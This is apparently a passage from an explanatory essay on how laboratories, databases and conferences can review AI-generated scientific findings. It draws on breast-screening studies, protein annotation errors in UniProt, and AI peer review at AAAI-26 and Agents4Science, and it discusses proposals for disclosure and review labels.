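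AI help has been less effective in open-ended medical reasoning, which is closer to judging a hypothesis than reading a scan is. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of such help. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, against 74% for those who could not, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with access to it mostly failed to benefit from its better answers, which is the reverse of automation bias. GPT-4 is now old, but it is probably still difficult to know when to trust a model.

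Similar experiments in which professional scientists or mathematicians judge AI-written work, with and without AI comments, are hard to find. The closest is the FactReview study, in which ten students found more problems in papers, and in less time, when they had an AI report. The study did not test whether the students would believe false statements planted in those reports. A laboratory could easily do this by adding one false criticism to some of the reports and removing one true one.

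Experts disagree with each other, which makes any such experiment harder to score. Five graders split four to one on one Erdős proof, and breast screening shows why a sorted queue would contain many such cases. Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied pairs of readers in England. When the second reader could not see the first reader's decision, the two disagreed about only 3.6% of all women, but about 39% of the women whom the first reader wanted to recall. Experts agree easily on the clear cases, which a routing rule removes, so a laboratory should not expect high agreement on the rest.

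### Arranging the queue

A laboratory can choose when its experts see the machine's score. Cooper and colleagues used data on 1.12 million women to compare screening centres that showed the second reader the first reader's decision with centres that hid it. Among women attending for the first time, second readers agreed with the first reader's decision to recall a woman 74.7% of the time when they could see it and 69.8% when they could not. Hiding the decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. First readers also recalled fewer women at the centres that hid their decisions. Hiding the decisions from second readers could not have caused this, so the centres may have differed in other ways.

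Kunar tested how students with no experience of reading mammograms used a computer's marks on the images. In one experiment, the marks appeared either with the image or only after the student had searched it. Students who searched first missed fewer cancers overall and raised no more false alarms. In another experiment, students could choose whether to see the marks and chose to see them on only 34% of images, so optional advice may go unused.

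One objection to this design is that people search an image less thoroughly when they know a machine will check it afterwards, and Kunar cites eye-tracking evidence for this. Asking experts for a first verdict still seems worthwhile in a two-hour review, because writing it down takes only a few minutes. It also gives the laboratory a record of what its experts can do unaided, which it needs to train a routing rule.

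Hiding the score achieves little if the expert knows that the queue contains only doubtful findings. The laboratory could mix its ten weekly audits with the 40 findings that the system trusts least, without labeling which are which. About a third of the combined queue would be wrong, so the expert would have reason to check the audited findings carefully. Mixing might also reduce false alarms on the doubtful findings, because errors would be slightly less common than in a queue of doubtful findings alone. This is a guess from the visual-search results and needs to be tested on scientific work.

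Inserting known errors is another way to keep people alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, a quarter of the displays contained an inserted target, and the students learned afterwards where it had been. The students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without the insertions. In a separate experiment, inserting only one kind of target did not help students find the other kind. Planted sign errors might therefore not help a mathematician notice a wrong definition.

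The benefit may also be only a greater willingness to report a target. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, replaced the second reader with extra images that always contained a target, which kept the workload the same. In their more realistic experiment, people found more targets but raised more false alarms, and they distinguished images with targets from images without them about as well as with double reading. Chen and Howe had hoped to recommend a clinical trial but decided against it.

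Planting errors on that scale would reduce the number of real errors the imaginary laboratory's experts catch. If they catch 68% of errors, they would find about 14 of the 20 errors in 50 reviews. If planted errors took up a quarter of those reviews, the experts would see only 15 real errors and find about 11 of them, even at a catch rate of 75.6%. Planting errors suits work in which each case takes seconds.

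A smaller number of planted errors could still help correct the audit's error rate. If experts report errors in 4.8% of audited findings and catch 70% of the errors planted among them, the true rate is about 4.8/0.7, or 6.9%. With 20 planted errors, which would take 40 expert hours, a measured catch rate of 70% means the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. The true error rate would then be between about 6% and 10%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, that range is too low.

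## What happens to the scientific record when findings go unreviewed?

The imaginary laboratory leaves 950 of its 1,000 weekly findings unread, and about 60 of those are wrong even when the confidence scores work as intended. An error does little harm if nobody uses it, but other researchers may build on it, or a program may copy it into a database. Biologists have faced this problem for decades because they can determine a protein's sequence much faster than its function.

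### Two hundred million protein records

UniProt, a public database of proteins, has two parts. Expert curators check every entry in Swiss-Prot, while software writes the entries in TrEMBL. UniProt (2026) counted 203,130,941 entries in its January 2026 release, of which 574,627 were in Swiss-Prot, so experts had reviewed about one entry in 350. UniProt's release statistics (2026) show 576,073 Swiss-Prot entries by 4 November, a net gain of 1,446 in nine months.

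Schnoes, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Annotation Error in Public Databases*, measured how often *annotations*, the descriptions of what each protein does, were wrong. They checked 7,255 entries that in 2005 carried the names of 37 enzyme families well characterised by experiments. In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In TrEMBL and two other databases that relied mainly on software, it averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the wider group the enzymes belonged to.

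Expert review probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Swiss-Prot favours well-studied proteins, which are easier to describe correctly. The 37 families were also unusually hard for software, because each has close relatives that catalyse different reactions.

Rembeza and Engqvist (2021) later found a similar problem through laboratory tests, reported in *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*. They examined one class of enzyme, which had 1,058 distinct sequences in the BRENDA database. They made the genes for 122 representative sequences and got testable proteins from 65. From the results and the structure of the other sequences, they concluded that at least 78% of the class was misannotated. They had picked a single class that was easy to test, so this figure is weak evidence of the average rate. But across all of BRENDA,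 nearly 18% of sequences did not resemble any enzyme that experiments had placed in the same class.

AI predictions can add to these errors. One research team used a neural network to assign precise functions to 453 poorly understood proteins from the bacterium *E. coli*, and tested three of the predictions in the laboratory. De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, then compared all 453 with databases and published experiments:

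| Experts' verdict | Predictions |
|---|---:|
| Correct, but already in UniProt | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt's description | 27 |
| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Inconsistent with existing evidence | 245 |

More than half the predictions were probably wrong, and only three were both right and new to UniProt. The original team's three laboratory tests had all appeared to succeed, but de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues accepted only one of those predictions, considered another uncertain, and rejected the third. The protein in the rejected prediction carried out the predicted reaction in a test tube, but over 10,000 times more slowly than the enzyme known to do that job in the cell.

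### How one error becomes many

Software often annotates a new protein by finding a similar one in the database and copying its description. Suppose each round of copying introduces mistakes into 3% of the correct descriptions, and nobody repairs the old ones. After n rounds,

share of wrong descriptions = 1 − 0.97ⁿ

The cumulative error rate is 3% after one round, 14% after five and 26% after ten. The software is as accurate in the tenth round as in the first, but by then it has more earlier errors to copy.

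Schnoes and colleagues found signs of this in GenBank NR, an archive of sequences that researchers submit. In their 37 families, almost none of the entries submitted in 1993 were wrong, compared with about 40% of those submitted in 2005. One bacterial protein was named mandelate racemase, although its sequence matched a different enzyme. Eleven very similar proteins in the archive had the same wrong name. The records didn't show where each name came from, so Schnoes and colleagues could only infer that the errors had been copied.

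Missing sources also make errors hard to remove. When Schnoes and colleagues later rechecked a random sample of 111 of the wrong entries, 107 still had the same annotation and only three had been corrected. The archive's managers generally can't change an entry, because the annotation belongs to the submitter. Even when the submitter corrects an entry, the copies stay wrong. By contrast, the October mathematics manuscripts cited each other, so OpenAI could find and withdraw the two that relied on a faulty third.

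### What the curators read

UniProt's curators can't examine 200 million proteins, so they start from published experiments. Poux, Arighi and colleagues (2017) estimated in *On expert curation and scalability* that the curators looked at 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and added the contents of 8,000 to 10,000 to the database. Curators could usually judge a paper from its abstract. When five curators recorded their choices for six months, they judged 4,680 papers and found 814 (17%) that were both suitable and new to Swiss-Prot.

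Curators pass over papers that repeat what an entry already contains, offer weak evidence or have low priority. For one human enzyme, they used only 15 of 285 papers, according to *The UniProtKB guide to the human proteome*. A rejection can be temporary. Curators once left out a reported link between a gene and asthma because the evidence was limited, then added it about four years later, after other groups published more results. Reviewers could reconsider rejected hypotheses in the same way.

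Poux and colleagues, who work on UniProt or with it, conclude that expert curation can keep up with the literature. They found that at most 2–3% of new biomedical papers are relevant. Over a million are published each year, so that could still be 20,000 to 30,000 papers, two or three times as many as the curators complete. Keeping up with papers is also much easier than keeping up with proteins, most of which no paper describes.

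Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that 28.3 million entries included a standard description of a chemical reaction. Of these, 231,709 were reviewed, or about one for every 120 unreviewed entries. Many of the unreviewed descriptions come from software rules that transfer experimental results to similar proteins. Reviewing a protein that supplies such a rule can therefore improve thousands of entries with one correction.

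UniProt also uses AI to name proteins when it has no existing name to copy. A Google language model has named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". Even an error rate of 1% would mean 280,000 wrong names.

### AI reviewers as the first filter

Research papers normally get more review than protein entries, since a person reads each one before a journal or conference accepts it. Conferences have started to share this work with AI. AAAI-26, a major AI conference, piloted a language-model system that reviewed submissions alongside people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and the people who supervise reviewers. Respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy and suggestions for further research. However, the survey was optional, and authors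 may like a review for reasons other than its accuracy.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) offers stronger evidence, because scientists judged each criticism separately. Forty-five of them spent 469 hours rating whether 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals were correct, important and supported by enough evidence. On a combined measure, an AI reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the issues came up only in AI reviews. But the AI reviewers' criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so adding a second AI reviewer would probably reveal fewer new problems than adding a second person.

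At Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, AI systems were the papers' main authors, and AI reviewers decided which papers a person would see. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the conference received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models scored each complete paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers then used both sets of reviews to accept 48 papers.

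The filter reduced the number of papers that needed a human reader by 69%. The three models gave very different scores:

| AI reviewer | Average score, all papers | Average gap from the human score, 79 papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Adding two points to every paper's score from Gemini would not have changed the order of the papers, but the models also ranked the papers differently, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of models. A paper with scores of 3, 3 and 6 would average 4 and reach a human expert because of one enthusiastic review. Gemini's review of one paper called it "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had shown only their best results.

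The gaps in the table come only from papers that the AI reviewers rated highly, and selecting for high scores favours papers whose scores are too high. The gaps are therefore a poor guide to how well people and AI would have agreed on all 253 papers. No person scored the 174 papers that the AI reviewers cut, so nobody knows how many of them were good. If experts had read a random 30 of the 174 and found none worth accepting, about 15 good papers could still have been among the other 144.

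The conference also shows why a simple automatic check is worth running before any expert reads a paper. Software searched the web for every reference and flagged at least one as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers. A person could confirm that a reference doesn't exist in a few minutes, whereas judging the paper's argument could take hours.

### Checks that everyone assumed somebody had made

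A check can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. Kallel and El Louadi point out that a referee who reads a proof line by line also notices whether the theorem makes sense. When a computer checks the lines instead, nobody has to read the proof, and this second check disappears too. That seems to have happened with OpenAI's August release, although Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge that a specialist may have read the formal statements without leaving a record.

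People can also mistake an automatic check for a full review. The A-Lab announced "novel" materials based on software's reading of X-ray patterns, which people re-analysed by hand after outside chemists objected. OpenAI handled this better in August, when it labelled its formal work "agent-reviewed".

Readers are also likely to overestimate a system when its developers publish only the successes. OpenAI's August announcement gave the cost of solving each problem but not the number of problems the model had tried. A missing total doesn't make a computer-checked proof less certain, but it can change the conclusion drawn from experiments. If a laboratory tests 100 wrong hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work, about five will. A paper that described only those five would look like strong evidence that the system works, even though all five hypotheses were wrong.

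Finally, experts' attention goes to subjects that are already well known. Swiss-Prot covers 14,947 species, but the 20 with the most entries account for 21% of its entries. In the enzyme class that Rembeza and Engqvist studied, more than 90% of the sequences came from bacteria, yet 14 of the 17 that experts had characterised came from animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Software therefore had to annotate bacterial proteins using examples that were only distantly related to them. The mathematicians who began with the famous problems in the October release showed the same preference.

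### Disclosure and named reviewers

Kallel and El Louadi propose that anyone who announces AI-generated discoveries should report how many problems the system attempted and abandoned, how they chose the problems, and the full cost including failures. They would also require the hours people spent on review, the reviewers' names and qualifications, and a list of any definitions that don't come from a shared library. This remedy would take the least work, because developers already record most of the information. It would also help institutions plan for review. A company that solves 9% of the problems it tries, as OpenAI did in October, can estimate how many experts it will need before it starts on the next 4,000.

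Disclosure doesn't get the findings read, so Kallel and El Louadi want a named person, preferably a paid one, to certify that each formal statement matches the question it is supposed to answer. If that took two days per paper, the 300 manuscripts with Lean proofs in the October release would need 600 days, or nearly three years of one specialist's work. At $1,000 a day, that would cost $600,000, which a large AI company could easily afford. More specialists would do the work if they were paid, but pay could not quickly produce new ones in a field where only a handful of people understand the question.

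Naming the reviewer also helps if a statement later proves wrong, because other researchers know whom to ask and which other statements to recheck.

### Labels that show who has checked what

Review can also come in degrees. Kallel and El Louadi suggest four levels for computer-checked mathematics:

1. A computer has checked the proof.
2. The developers have also put the formal statements in separate files, so that people can check them.
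3. A named expert has checked the statements.
4. Somebody has also published an argument that the statements match the original questions.

They place OpenAI's August release at the second level and the May result, in effect, at the fourth. UniProt has used a simpler version for decades, keeping unreviewed entries in TrEMBL and reviewed ones in Swiss-Prot. Biologists can use TrEMBL to search widely and Swiss-Prot when they need reliable descriptions.

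A label helps only if it stays with the finding. Schnoes and colleagues found enzymes described as "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme", which seems to mean that one enzyme carries out two reactions. No such enzyme exists in that group. The phrase originally named a structural feature that many different enzymes share, and somebody had copied it without the word "domain". Schnoes and colleagues recommend *evidence codes*, short standard labels that show what supports each annotation and that software can copy along with it.

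They also recommend making less specific claims. About 85% of the errors they classified gave a protein a more precise function than the evidence supported. If the software had named only the broader group, it would often have been correct. A laboratory could do the same with its unread findings, for example by recording that a drug "changed this marker in one cell type" rather than that it "treats fibrosis".

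### Limits on what comes in

A journal or conference can cap the number of papers each author submits. This slows the arrival of findings and gives authors a reason to send only their best. But authors can easily evade the cap by adding names, and it treats a careful group with ten good results the same as a careless one.

UniProt now limits unreviewed entries by content. To reduce repetition and speed up searches, it keeps them mainly for selected *reference proteomes*, each a set of proteins that represents a species. In *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026) found that UniProt removed 125.9 million entries from its main database in 2025. As of January 2026, it had marked another 58.8 million for removal and planned to keep 141.1 million.

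Many of the removed entries were near-copies, so researchers lost less than one would expect from the numbers, and an archive still holds the sequences. But UniProt cut unevenly, keeping 62.5% of entries from organisms with complex cells and only 22.6% of those from archaea, single-celled organisms that often live in extreme places. Scientists know many archaea only from DNA in soil or water, which rarely yields a genome good enough to become a reference. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder warn that studies of early evolution may now miss whole branches of life if they search only the main database. A laboratory that limits its queue should likewise keep a searchable archive of what it leaves out, and check whether the limit mostly removes unfamiliar kinds of finding.

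### Public forums and paid tests

A different approach is to publish everything and let readers choose. In September 2026, the mathematician Marco Trombetti introduced ProofForum, a website where people can post AI-generated proofs and others can report gaps, repair arguments, identify earlier work or vouch for the result. Trombetti (2026) argues in *ProofForum* that checking a proof and rewriting it clearly are mathematical contributions that deserve credit. The site could also show which problems AI has already attempted, so that other groups don't repeat the same search.

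Trombetti posted several AI-generated solutions to group theory problems on ProofForum without checking every detail, as an experiment to see whether anyone else would. That is reasonable on a site where everybody knows the proofs are unchecked. But the forum only makes reading proofs more rewarding and does not assign anyone to do it, and the proofs that most need a reader may be the ones nobody finds interesting. ProofForum could reduce this problem by listing which unchecked results other posts rely on and offering to pay people to read those first.

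In laboratory science, the equivalent is to pay for experiments. Google DeepMind suggests that public research institutes rent bench space and equipment time to people who want to test AI predictions. The company has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London. Unlike disclosure and labels, this funding adds capacity directly. But if companies pay for the tests, they will tend to choose their most promising predictions. Funders could correct for this by reserving a tenth of the experiments for predictions chosen at random and publishing all the results.

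### Could AI slow science down?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in their 2025 essay *Could AI Slow Science?* that producing more papers is not the same as making progress. The number of papers has grown enormously, but by many measures progress has not sped up to match. If the main obstacle is absorbing and testing ideas, then using AI to produce more of them won't speed up progress, and could even slow it by burying good work and encouraging researchers to rely on results they don't understand.

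The protein databases support part of this argument. Sequencing became faster and prediction methods improved, yet the share of wrong annotations rose in both the families that Schnoes and colleagues studied and the class that Rembeza and Engqvist tested. But biology did not come to a halt, and biologists still gained a great deal from having the sequences.

The opposing view is that AI review will improve as quickly as AI generation. This is plausible because an AI reviewer already outscored the best-rated human reviewer on each paper in ratings of reviews for *Nature*-family papers. The *E. coli* predictions also contained many errors that a capable reviewer could have caught without an experiment. For 119 of the 245 rejected predictions, published evidence already pointed to a different answer. For example, the network predicted that one protein makes mycothiol, which *E. coli* doesn't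 produce. In the other 126, the network gave the same few functions to many unrelated proteins, which simple software could flag.

An AI system that can search the literature should be able to find most errors of this kind, and it could check all 453 predictions in far less time than a team of specialists. Automated review may therefore catch up quickly where the evidence against a finding already exists. But neither people nor databases had enough information to settle the 42 uncertain predictions. A better reviewer could suggest which of these to test first, but the tests would still require growing the bacteria.
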